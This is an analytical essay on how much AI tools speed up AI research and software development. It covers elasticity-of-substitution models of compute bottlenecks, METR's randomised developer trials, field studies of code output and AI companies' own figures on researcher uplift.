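A thought experiment compares three AI companies. NormalCorp resembles a future AI company. AutomatedCorp is the same company after full automation, with AI researchers who work 50 times as fast as people and so do 50 years of thinking in one calendar year. SlowCorp has less labour than NormalCorp by roughly the same factor. The author who proposed the comparison guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves. If losing that much labour slows progress by a factor of 10, gaining it should speed progress up by at least a similar factor, and his guess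 for AutomatedCorp is about 20. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be far slower but AutomatedCorp hardly faster has to explain why extra labour would stop mattering at exactly the amount companies have today.

The comparison already allows for some differences between the two moves. It counts AutomatedCorp's 50-fold larger staff as worth only about three times as much, because large teams duplicate each other's work. One commenter still thought that 1,000 teams might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and preferred an estimate of 10 to 20.

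Another objection is that SlowCorp would fail partly because today's methods suit today's ratio of people to chips. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each researcher but only one week to use them, which is too short for an ordinary large training run. A company that had always worked under those conditions would have automated its tests and learned to train a model in a day. AutomatedCorp has time to adapt its methods, so the fair comparison is with a SlowCorp that has also adapted, which is hard to imagine.

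### Labour and computing power

A formula makes clear what the thought experiment takes for granted. Economists often combine two inputs with a function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, σ. If research labour L and experiment compute K have equal weight, research output is:

F = (½ K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

If compute stays at 1 and the researcher uplift is L, the formula becomes the square root of L at an elasticity of 1. At an elasticity of 0.5 it becomes 1/(½ + ½/L), which is Amdahl's law for a process half of which never gets faster. The last section tied Amdahl's law to an elasticity of 0 because people there could move their time from one task to another, whereas here spare researchers can't be turned into chips.

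| Researcher uplift | Progress speedup if σ = 1 | Progress speedup if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.22 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.98 |

At an uplift of 1.5, the two cases differ by 2%, far less than the error in any measurement of research progress. At an uplift of 100, progress is 10 times as fast in one case and just under twice as fast in the other. The cases nearly agree at small uplifts because a small increase in labour raises output in proportion to labour's weight, whatever the elasticity. The elasticity makes a large difference only once labour has grown much more than compute.

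Greenblatt's rule, which raises uplift to the power 0.55, is the same formula with an elasticity of 1 and slightly more weight on labour. Under that rule, the progress speedup at laboratory A in the last section jumped to about 12.6 when automation was complete. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, the yearly speedups would be 1.11, 1.25, 1.42, 1.66 and 1.98. Research would be fully automated on the same date, but progress would never accelerate abruptly. An early speedup near 1.1 is consistent with both outcomes.

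An elasticity below 1 always sets a ceiling on the speedup, but the ceiling can be high. With equal weights, the ceiling is 2x at an elasticity of 0.5, 16x at 0.8 and 512x at 0.9. Showing that compute is a bottleneck in the economist's sense therefore doesn't show that acceleration will be small.

If the elasticity is 1, the imaginary company with 50 times less labour does research about 7 times slower, and the one with 50 times more does it about 7 times faster. At 0.5, the same cut slows research 25-fold, while the same increase less than doubles its pace. So someone can consistently expect SlowCorp to do very badly and AutomatedCorp to gain little. The thought experiment's author compares this to growing wheat, where losing most of the water ruins the crop and extra water adds little. He doubts that AI research works this way, because the compute available for it grew more than ten-million-fold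 in the 12 years after AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. He argues that if research worked well only within a narrow range of chips per researcher, it should have left that range long ago.

A commenter answered that he was counting the wrong input. The input that matters may be the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest model, and that number may not have risen, because the largest models grew too. On this view, if researchers had kept getting more chips but could never run anything bigger than AlexNet, the chips would soon have stopped helping. Similarly, researchers might not have discovered how to train models that reason by experimenting only on models the size of GPT-2.

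The author replied that results from small experiments often do carry over to larger models, and that a company could also optimise models somewhat smaller than the largest it could train. He estimates that working at a thousandth of full scale would set a laboratory back by a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which a much faster laboratory might soon make up. But another commenter noted that many ideas that help small models do nothing for large ones, or harm them, and guessed that companies usually test new methods within a factor of 100 of the final size.

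### Estimates of the elasticity

The best-known attempt to measure the elasticity produced opposite results for these two versions of the question. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) collected data on staff, wages, chip prices and computing power for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As chips became cheaper relative to researchers, companies bought more compute per researcher, and Whitfill and Wu used the size of that response to estimate how easily one replaces the other.

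Treating raw compute as the input gave an estimated elasticity of 2.58, which means that labour and compute replace each other easily. Treating the number of near-frontier experiments as the input gave −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, where extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Compute became cheaper over the period, but frontier models grew so much that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. The same purchases therefore suggest easy substitution under the first measure and little or none under the second.

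The gap between the two figures is too wide to be sampling noise. Even with the larger of Whitfill and Wu's error estimates, the first figure stays above about 1.3 and the second below about 0.7. In the equal-weights example, an uplift of 100 would make progress about 35 times faster if the figure is 2.58 and no faster if it is 0. Their data can't show which account is right, and each has a weakness. If raw compute were the correct input, adding training run size to the calculation should not have changed the result, but it did.

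The estimate for near-frontier experiments depends on an especially weak assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute over time, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, though that number is the quantity whose effect they wanted to measure. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments in the same year used nine times as much compute as its final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but two estimates that differ by a factor of 27 give little reason to trust that it did. The whole analysis uses 27 observations, one per company and year.

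Which account is right also affects whether AI could set off explosive progress. Whitfill and Wu derive the conditions for this when AI fully replaces human researchers and the stock of chips is fixed. If the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor is above 1, extra research effort only has to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which they consider possible. If it is below 1, each improvement would have to make the next one easier to find, even without more effort. Whitfill and Wu find that condition fairly implausible, and under it human researchers alone could have produced the explosion. Tadepalli's simulations, in which progress took off about half the time, do not address this question. His model uses compute only to run the AI researchers, and he warns that it does not cover shortages of compute for experiments or training.

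Training compute may also limit progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms have improved faster for large models than for small ones, by a factor of about 2.5 a year compared with 1.5. If the best new methods help only in larger training runs, AI could discover them quickly, but they wouldn't make models much better until more chips were available. However, researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because runs kept growing. If the stock of chips were fixed, they would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs.

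An experiment could be more informative than the price data. Cunningham and colleagues propose that a laboratory randomly assign different amounts of labour and compute to its teams and compare their progress. Because this would be expensive, they also suggest asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. They list no results from either method.

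### A feedback loop below its threshold

The elasticity determines how much extra research labour can speed up progress. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that, for progress to then sustain itself, research productivity must rise by at least 15% for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Even generous staff reports imply a rise of only about 9%.

Across past models, multiplying training compute by about 2.7 has added roughly 6.5 points to the index. The 15% estimate rests on two assumptions: that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency adds as many points, and that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both tripled each year, so a given percentage of extra research effort produces the same percentage of extra efficiency. For 6.5 points to produce the next 2.7-fold gain in efficiency, each point must then raise research effort by about 15%.

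The conclusion depends heavily on these numbers. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year. If research inputs still tripled each year, that would lower the threshold to about 7%. The 9% from staff reports would exceed it, but the 2% to 4% implied by METR's survey would not. The threshold could also be higher. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal use of coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, so research inputs may now be growing much faster. If they grew ninefold a year and efficiency only threefold, the threshold would be about 31%. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough. They are more confident that the feedback is getting stronger, because recent models have raised research productivity much more than the earliest ones did.

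A stronger loop may not stay strong, however. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves one part of model training until another part limits progress. If training has two steps that use equal compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of ten, the total falls by only 45%. Some parts also have a natural limit. For example, low-level chip code that already runs at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where people can check results easily, as in making a model run faster, and less with new architectures. A laboratory could therefore accelerate and then slow down again, so the size of a speedup alone does not show whether there is a bottleneck.

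### Slow acceleration across a whole economy

Tasks that machines couldn't do also limited the gains from earlier automation. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model the American economy as a set of tasks that cannot easily replace one another, which they call weak links. In their model, unlimited output on 99% of the tasks still gives limited output overall. They estimate that if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, nearly all private-sector productivity growth since then would have disappeared, even though machines kept improving at the tasks already automated. Growth continued because firms kept automating new tasks.

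Projecting this forward, they find that growth speeds up for at least 75 years, but slowly at first, with output per person only 4% above its old trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060. They model three futures. In one, automation eventually covers everything and growth becomes explosive. In another, people keep a small set of tasks forever and growth falls back to the slow rate at which people improve. The third lies between them. Output per person looks much the same in all three for the first 75 years, so we could not tell from even decades of modest growth which future was coming.

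These projections are weak evidence about the pace inside an AI laboratory. Jones and Tonetti fit their model to historical automation, whereas AI models can improve a great deal in a year and a laboratory can adopt them within days. Their paper is also very preliminary, and they say its weakest part is their measure of how fast tasks become automated, which they got by asking ChatGPT. The paper does support one of the sceptic's points, that a few weak links can delay the gains from automation for a very long time.

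### When a small speedup does point to a bottleneck

A small progress speedup is weak evidence of a bottleneck when AI does little of the work, because progress would then speed up only slightly whether or not there was a bottleneck. It becomes strong evidence if we can establish separately that AI does most of the work and does it fast. The table shows the expected progress speedup if AI makes its share of the work 10 times faster, for three elasticities of substitution between labour and compute, again with equal weights.

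| Automated share | Researcher uplift | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.22 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 1.35 | 1.29 | 1.08 |
| 80% | 3.57 | 1.89 | 1.56 | 1.08 |
| 90% | 5.26 | 2.29 | 1.68 | 1.08 |

Suppose a laboratory measures a progress speedup of 1.1, with a standard error of 0.2. If AI does 20% of the work, that result is about equally likely whether the elasticity is 0.1 or 0.5. If AI does 80%, the result is about 14 times as likely at 0.1 as at 0.5. In that case, a forecaster who had thought the two elasticities equally probable should now be about 93% sure of 0.1, the tighter bottleneck.

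The test depends on measuring the share properly, which requires knowing how long each kind of work took before AI, who does it now, and how much faster it gets done. A count of AI-written code or a score on benchmark tasks would not be enough. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* calls for much the same thing, a profile of how much AI speeds up each activity in AI research, and notes that nobody seems to have seriously tried even to list the activities. A laboratory would also have to wait long enough for faster research to show up in a finished model, since otherwise a delay would look like a bottleneck.

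Even a well-measured small speedup would leave two explanations open. Research might be short of compute, or of something harder to buy, such as judgement. If compute is the limit, progress should speed up when the laboratory buys more chips, but a shortage of judgement should last until models acquire it.

Anthropic's figures allow only a rough version of the test. If AI caused the whole 1.9-fold rise in pace that METR measured at Anthropic, equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5 would require a researcher uplift of about 19. Users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated their own uplift at 12, which would count against such a tight limit. If AI caused only two thirds of the rise, an uplift of 4 would be enough, and the limit could be real.

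The early trials can't show a bottleneck of this kind. In METR's 2025 trial, developers took longer with AI on the tasks it was supposed to speed up, so the tool fell short before any scarcity of chips or judgement could matter.

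## What have trials and field studies of software developers found?

Most direct measurements of how much AI helps skilled workers come from software developers, who took up AI early and whose work leaves a detailed record. Their work overlaps with AI research, which also involves writing and debugging code. By mid-2025 several studies had found gains. In one experiment, developers with an AI assistant wrote a simple web server 56% faster. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) points out that the model's training data probably included many such programs, so the result may not carry over to ordinary work. Other studies counted what developers produced in their normal jobs and found increases of 14% to 51%. But AI can raise those counts without anyone getting more done, for instance by writing the same program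 in more lines.

### METR's trial of early 2025

Becker and colleagues designed METR's trial to avoid both problems. They recruited 16 experienced developers who regularly worked on large open-source projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on theirs for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, split any that would take more than two hours, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Because the tasks were listed before the coin flip, access to AI could not affect which tasks were counted.

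On tasks that allowed AI, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the slowdown could be trivial or large, but a speedup is unlikely. Before starting, the developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts surveyed by METR had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively.

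The raw averages differed by 34%. The tasks on which developers could use AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by their forecasts, and METR's estimate of 19% adjusts for that.

METR examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and they slowed down more on the kinds of task they knew best. AI did worse in large, complicated codebases. It also lacked knowledge that the developers had never written down, such as which odd line of code had to stay because older software depended on it. Its suggestions were unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of them, sometimes after spending a long time checking or repairing one they ended up rejecting.

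The remaining explanation is that the developers were too optimistic about AI. They were free not to use it, so it could hardly have slowed them down if they had judged correctly where it helped. The trial therefore tested their judgement about when to use AI as well as the tools. METR treats all five explanations as suggestive because the sample is too small to separate them reliably.

One participant, the only active maintainer of a program that imitates a web browser, later described his 19 tasks, nine of which allowed AI. The agent ignored the style of the existing code despite many examples in neighbouring folders. When he asked for a large batch of similar tests, he refined his instructions until it produced three or four in a row that needed no changes, but then it went wrong again and he had to restart it. A different model kept adding a constant that is not in the official web standard.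 He thought writing repetitive code this way was more fun but no faster. Two of his AI tasks took more than four hours each, though he had estimated half an hour for one and an hour for the other. He wondered whether he had just been unlucky, but he had both overestimated and underestimated how long tasks would take, with AI and without it.

He had barely used AI agents before the trial, though he doubted that this explained much. METR's data support his doubt, since developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor.

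### Felt speed and measured speed

The developers felt that they were working 1.25 times as fast with AI, but they were working about 0.84 times as fast. They overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5, even after weeks of experience. Their error was mainly about how much difference AI made, since their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, whether or not they used AI.

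A developer who has just finished a task with AI doesn't know how long it would have taken without AI. She may judge by effort instead, and some participants said that AI made the work easier even when it didn't save time. The screen recordings suggest how this could happen. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing instructions, waiting, reading the AI's output, and doing nothing visible on screen.

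This gap is the main reason to distrust surveys that ask laboratory staff how much AI helps them. It is less clear how to correct those surveys. If people always overestimate by a factor of 1.5, a reported fourfold gain is really about 2.7-fold. But the trial measured the error only where the true effect was close to zero, and the error may be smaller when the gain is large enough to be obvious.

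The trial measured speedup on tasks that took two hours on average, and the developers used tools more than a year older than those Anthropic's staff were using in October 2026. METR warned against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, which are common in AI research. Even if the result did apply, the researcher who spends 10 of her 40 hours on code would need 11.9 hours for the same coding, and her total output would fall by less than 5%. The trial showed that AI did not help with this kind of coding in spring 2025, but that has almost no bearing on how much a more capable AI could speed up research.

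### The follow-up of late 2025

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers. Ten had taken part in the first, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and newer. Together they submitted more than 800 tasks. METR again assigned AI at random, but paid $50 an hour instead of $150. METR (2026) published the results the following February. The table converts the results of both trials into task speedups.

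| | Change in time per task | Task speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, developers' forecast | −24% | 1.32 |
| Early 2025, developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 1.25 |
| Early 2025, measured | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| Late 2025, returning developers | −18% (−38% to +9%) | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
| Late 2025, new developers | −4% (−15% to +9%) | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |

The evidence that better tools turned a slowdown into a speedup within a few months is weak. Both intervals from the later trial include a slowdown, and only ten of the original 16 developers came back, so the two trials studied different groups.

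METR called the new data an unreliable signal, mainly because of selection effects, which are distortions that arise when the people or tasks in a study are not typical. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in 2. The pay cut probably made both problems worse.

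A study can miss most of the gain from AI if developers withhold a few tasks. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take 2 hours by hand and 1.9 hours with AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. Together they take 56 hours by hand and 19.2 hours with AI, a speedup of 2.9. If she submits only the first eight, METR measures a speedup of 1.05. METR argued that the bias was limited because selection seemed to affect only a minority of developers and tasks. In this example, the withheld tasks are only a fifth of the total but account for 40 of the 56 hours of work by hand.

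Some developers also left trial tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran an agent on one task while they worked on another, and could not say how long the first had taken. METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier, but that its estimates of the speedup were likely too low and were only very weak evidence of how much the speedup had changed.

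### How much the gain varied

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blog post from outside METR, reanalyzed the data METR collected for signs of the missing tasks. It estimated a speedup of 6% across the whole sample, 12% for tasks on which developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% for the rest. The developer who gained most had an estimated speedup of 25%.

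This pattern supports METR's suspicion, because developers seem partly able to predict which tasks AI will help with, and those are the tasks they said they withheld. TFD then roughly estimated that the overall speedup would be about 20% if half of the tasks and developers were missing and the missing ones had gains similar to the largest in the data.

That figure is neither a best guess nor an upper limit. TFD chose the one-hour cutoff after trying others, because it gave larger differences, and did not estimate the uncertainty. But the figure could still be too low, because the adjustment assumes that the missing tasks gained no more than the best ones in the sample. A task that AI cuts from 20 hours to 2 is far outside the range of gains in the sample.

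### Work that a fixed list of tasks leaves out

Even if every developer had submitted and finished every task, the trials would have missed part of AI's effect, because people choose work partly by how long it takes. Suppose a developer could build a tool that would save her 5 hours over the coming year. She won't build it if it takes 20 hours by hand, but she will if AI lets her build it in 2 hours, for a net gain of 3 hours. A trial that uses her list of planned tasks would miss this gain because the tool was never on the list.

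Adding such tasks to the list would not solve the problem. If the developer submits the tool and is randomly assigned to work without AI, she spends 20 hours on something she would never have built without it. METR then records that AI saves 18 hours, when its real value to her was 3 hours. A trial with fixed tasks can therefore err in either direction. It measures how much faster people finish assigned tasks, but not what they would choose to do once those tasks took little time. Kwa's distinction between uplift on old tasks and uplift in value is meant to capture this difference.

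Working in parallel causes a similar difficulty. The participant who maintains the browser program wrote that he would now start agents on all nine of his AI tasks at once and review what they produced. Any one task might take longer from start to finish than doing it by hand, but he would still get more done in a day. The first trial was not set up to measure this way of working.

These omissions probably matter more for research than for maintaining old software. Maintainers have a backlog of bugs that need fixing eventually, while researchers have far more ideas than they can test. When code takes less effort to write, different ideas become worth trying, provided researchers have the chips to run them.

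METR has considered randomising whole developers, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. This would prevent people from withholding tasks, but people who dislike working without AI would be even less likely to join, and the estimates would be less precise. Field studies avoid the withholding problem by recording everything people produce, including work they would not have attempted without AI. But they don't assign AI use at random, and they have to count output instead of timing a known piece of work.

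### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Pull requests are proposed changes to shared code, which colleagues normally review before merging. The developers used Cursor and later Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with models up to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). These tools were about a year newer than those in METR's first trial.

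Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. AI may not have caused all of that rise, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after first using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use. By April 2026, they estimated that AI had raised output by a factor of 1.46, which they treat as their main result.

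This number is less certain than it looks. Heavy users may produce more because they use AI, or use AI more because they have more to produce. Two stricter methods, which compare each adopter only with developers who had not yet adopted, lower the estimated average effect of adoption from about 1.42 to between 1.14 and 1.18, and neither result is clearly different from zero. He and colleagues reply that these methods wrongly attribute growth caused by AI to the passage of time. They also could not separate the effect of better models from that of developers' growing experience. A made-up release date, in a month without any new model, appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

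He and colleagues found that the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, whereas developers trying to inflate a target count could most easily do so by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Features and bug fixes also increased faster than routine maintenance, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. These results make simple gaming of the count unlikely, but they don't show how useful the added code was.

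The gain also depended on the age of the project. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% is not statistically distinguishable from zero. This fits METR's first result, since its developers worked on projects that were about ten years old on average. The results also suggest that short studies find small effects partly because they end before people have learned to use the tools.

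Reviewers struggled to keep up. The number of pull requests at the company tripled while the number of people reviewing them rose by half, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%. Pull requests the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others of the same size by the same author.

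Human review was therefore a bottleneck, but within months the company had handed much of it to AI. The automated share of work grows through changes like this. Whether this one was a good idea depends on the quality of the resulting code. The company did not reverse a larger share of its changes than before, but He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects, and that code may become harder to maintain in ways that show up only years later.

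He and colleagues counted code changes, which is closer to researcher uplift than METR's task times because it includes new work, but it leaves out design, meetings and other work that doesn't produce code. They consider their result an upper bound for the industry because the company put no limit on spending on AI tools. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, about 20-fold, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold.

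An AI laboratory is also a favourable setting, with better models and plenty of new code. But if AI made our researcher's coding 1.46 times as fast and changed nothing else, her 10 hours of coding would take under 7, an uplift of about 1.09. By Greenblatt's rule, that would make progress about 1.05 times as fast, a change too small to notice in the pace of new models. A doubling of a company's pull requests is therefore weak evidence of how fast a laboratory is improving its AI.

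### From written code to released software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang traced gains in coding through the later stages of software development. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, and distinguished three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete, from 2022, suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents, from early 2025, edit files while the developer watches. Autonomous agents, from May 2025, take a whole task and return a finished pull request. The adopters in the study started using these tools in 2022 or during 2025, so the results mostly exclude 2026 models.

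Demirer and colleagues compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier, when fewer people had AI. Commits, which are saved sets of changes, rose by 40% with autocomplete, by 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and by 180% with all three generations of tools, but later stages of development grew much less.

| Stage | Output with all three generations of tools |
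|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as much |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A release is a version of the program that people can install and use. Producing one requires decisions that more code does not settle, such as what belongs in the product and whether it works well enough. Demirer and colleagues model each stage as a combination of the previous stage's output and human effort. They use the shrinking gains to estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort.

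To see how tight such a bottleneck is, suppose a stage depends equally on incoming work and human effort, so that 1% more of either raises its output by about 0.5%. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 and the same human effort, 2.5 times as much incoming work multiplies output by about 1.23, and unlimited incoming work multiplies it by only 1.26. Once the incoming work has more than doubled, better tools at the earlier stage add almost nothing to this stage's output.

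The estimated elasticity of 0.25 is lower than the 0.61 that Tadepalli uses for research. Putting 0.25 into his formula lowers the ceiling on output when AI can do half the tasks from 5.9 times to 2.5 times. This is only an illustration, because the two elasticities describe different things and Demirer and colleagues assume that people do not shift effort to the later stages as code becomes easier to produce.

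The study has weaknesses that could make the drop between stages look larger than it is. It counts releases without measuring how much each one contains, so a developer who puts twice as many features into each monthly release shows no gain. The release figure comes only from developers who had published a release in the weeks before they adopted AI, a small part of the sample. Developers may also start using a new tool just as they begin a busy period. Demirer and colleagues tested for this by applying the same method to two non-AI tools, and found very small effects.

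App stores show a similar pattern. More new apps appeared from mid-2025, with the largest increases in Apple's store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces Demirer and colleagues examined. The additional apps may be of poor quality, or people may take longer to find and adopt new software than programmers now take to write it.

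App downloads have no close equivalent in AI research, because a laboratory can test a change to its training method by running it and reading the score, without waiting for customers to notice. The later stages of research depend more on chips and on deciding which results to trust, so the 1.3-fold rise in releases is a poor estimate of how much AI speeds up the work. But the pattern of a large gain at one stage and a small one in the final product still applies.

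Under the same model, that could change if AI helped with later stages. The tools that Demirer and colleagues studied helped with every stage up to the pull request and with none after it. A gain at a later stage has fewer human steps left to pass through, so even a modest improvement there can raise final output more than a huge improvement in writing code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI was already used in review.

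## What do AI companies' figures on their own researchers show?

AI companies have data that outside trials lack. Their researchers use the newest models, sometimes months before release, and they work on AI rather than on old software projects. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much code their staff produce, how much research their models carry out, and how much staff think they gain from AI. These figures come from logs, ratings and polls, not from randomised comparisons, and each company decides what to count and publish. After METR's November assessment, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

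### Code volume

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The amount of code each engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose to 8 times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic warns that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since the figure measures quantity and not quality, but adds that the company does not reward people for writing more lines.

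The 80% is a share of lines of code, not the share of research that has been automated, and some of the code in today's much larger output would never have been written by hand. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic says this work would not otherwise have happened, so the estimate measures Claude's speed at such fixes, not their value.

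For the researcher who spends a quarter of her week on code, faster coding can still speed up her old mix of work by a factor of at most 1.33. The share of her code that AI writes, whether 80% or 100%, can't show that she has passed that limit. The eightfold rise in code volume is more informative because it shows how people responded once code became easy to produce.

### From eight times the code to researcher uplift

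In July 2026, Kwa tried to work out what that rise implies for researcher uplift. He presents the result as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

He divides research into code and everything else, and assumes at first that its value is a weighted product of the two:

Y = c^β × o^(1−β)

Here c is the quantity of code, o is the quantity of other work, and β is the share of researchers' time spent on code before AI. Kwa assumes that AI gives no help with the other work, so o stays the same. If code output grows by a factor of M, the value of research grows by a factor of M^β. He sets β at 0.5, roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. With M = 8, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

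A weighted product implies an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other work. Kwa varies the elasticity and finds that the result hardly changes. If extra code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers would shift hours away from coding, so AI would need to have made coding enormously faster for code output to rise eightfold. If extra code is a good replacement, they would spend more hours coding, and a smaller speedup would explain the rise.

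| Elasticity between code and other work | Task speedup on coding needed for 8 times the code | Share of time now spent on code | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

Kwa considers elasticities below 0.5 unlikely, because they would mean that Anthropic's staff code more than 23 times as fast as before but spend less than 17% of their time coding. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how its researchers now divide their time.

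At an elasticity of 0, where Amdahl's law holds strictly, researchers could not produce eight times the code. Those who spent half their time on code could at most double their code output before running out of other work to go with it, and those who spent a quarter could raise it only 1.33-fold. So an eightfold rise means either that researchers found good uses for the extra code, in which case their uplift can exceed the limit from Amdahl's law, or that much of the extra code did little for research.

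Kwa takes seriously the second possibility, that AI may use more lines than a person would to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, the ten developers who could be compared added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Dividing by 1.83, the middle of that range, would reduce the eightfold rise to about 4.4-fold. He doubts that extra lines explain much more than a factor of 2, because code per person went from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 and then 8 times in the next two quarters, when AI was already writing most of it.

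People also write code they barely need. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other and a complete rerun of a project's statistics for one sanity check. Directing an AI to write code can be fun, so researchers may do more of it than their work requires. AI may help most with low-stakes code, and when Kwa allows for that, the uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. Correcting for wordiness as well lowers it to between 1.84 and 2.08.

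Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible but objects to inferring so much from a single measure. He suggests that AI might write 1.5 times as many lines as necessary and that about half of the code might be nearly worthless. Useful code would then have grown only about 2.5-fold, and Kwa's argument would fail. Rush also worries more than Kwa about whom the figure covers. Anthropic divides by the number of people who contributed code in the previous twelve months, so a change in who contributes could change the average.

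The share of time spent on code matters as much as these corrections. Kwa writes that a more thorough analysis should vary this share, and the table does so using his basic formula.

| Time spent on code before AI | Limit on the old mix of work | Uplift if useful code grew 8-fold | 4.4-fold | 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.33 | 1.68 | 1.45 | 1.26 |
| 33% | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.64 | 1.36 |
| 50% | 2 | 2.83 | 2.1 | 1.58 |

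Even with no discount, the formula gives an uplift above 2 only if researchers spent more than a third of their time on code. The eightfold rise is an average across contributors, so the uplift would be lower if the gains were uneven. If a tenth of staff produced 50 times as much code and the rest 3.3 times as much, the average rise would still be eightfold, but at β = 0.5 the average uplift would be about 2.35 instead of 2.83.

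All these figures assume that AI helps only with code, so they are too low if it also speeds up the rest of the work. If it made the rest 1.3 times as fast, Kwa's 2.83 would become 3.22. His central guess for the uplift from help with code alone is about 2.5. That seems high if the correct share is nearer a quarter than a half. But an uplift near 1, which the early trials found, is hard to reconcile with the code figures on any of these assumptions.

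OpenAI has published less about code. The Free Press Journal reports that code shipped per contributor at OpenAI has also risen several-fold since before 2025, and that the company likewise cautioned against treating line counts as a measure of research progress.

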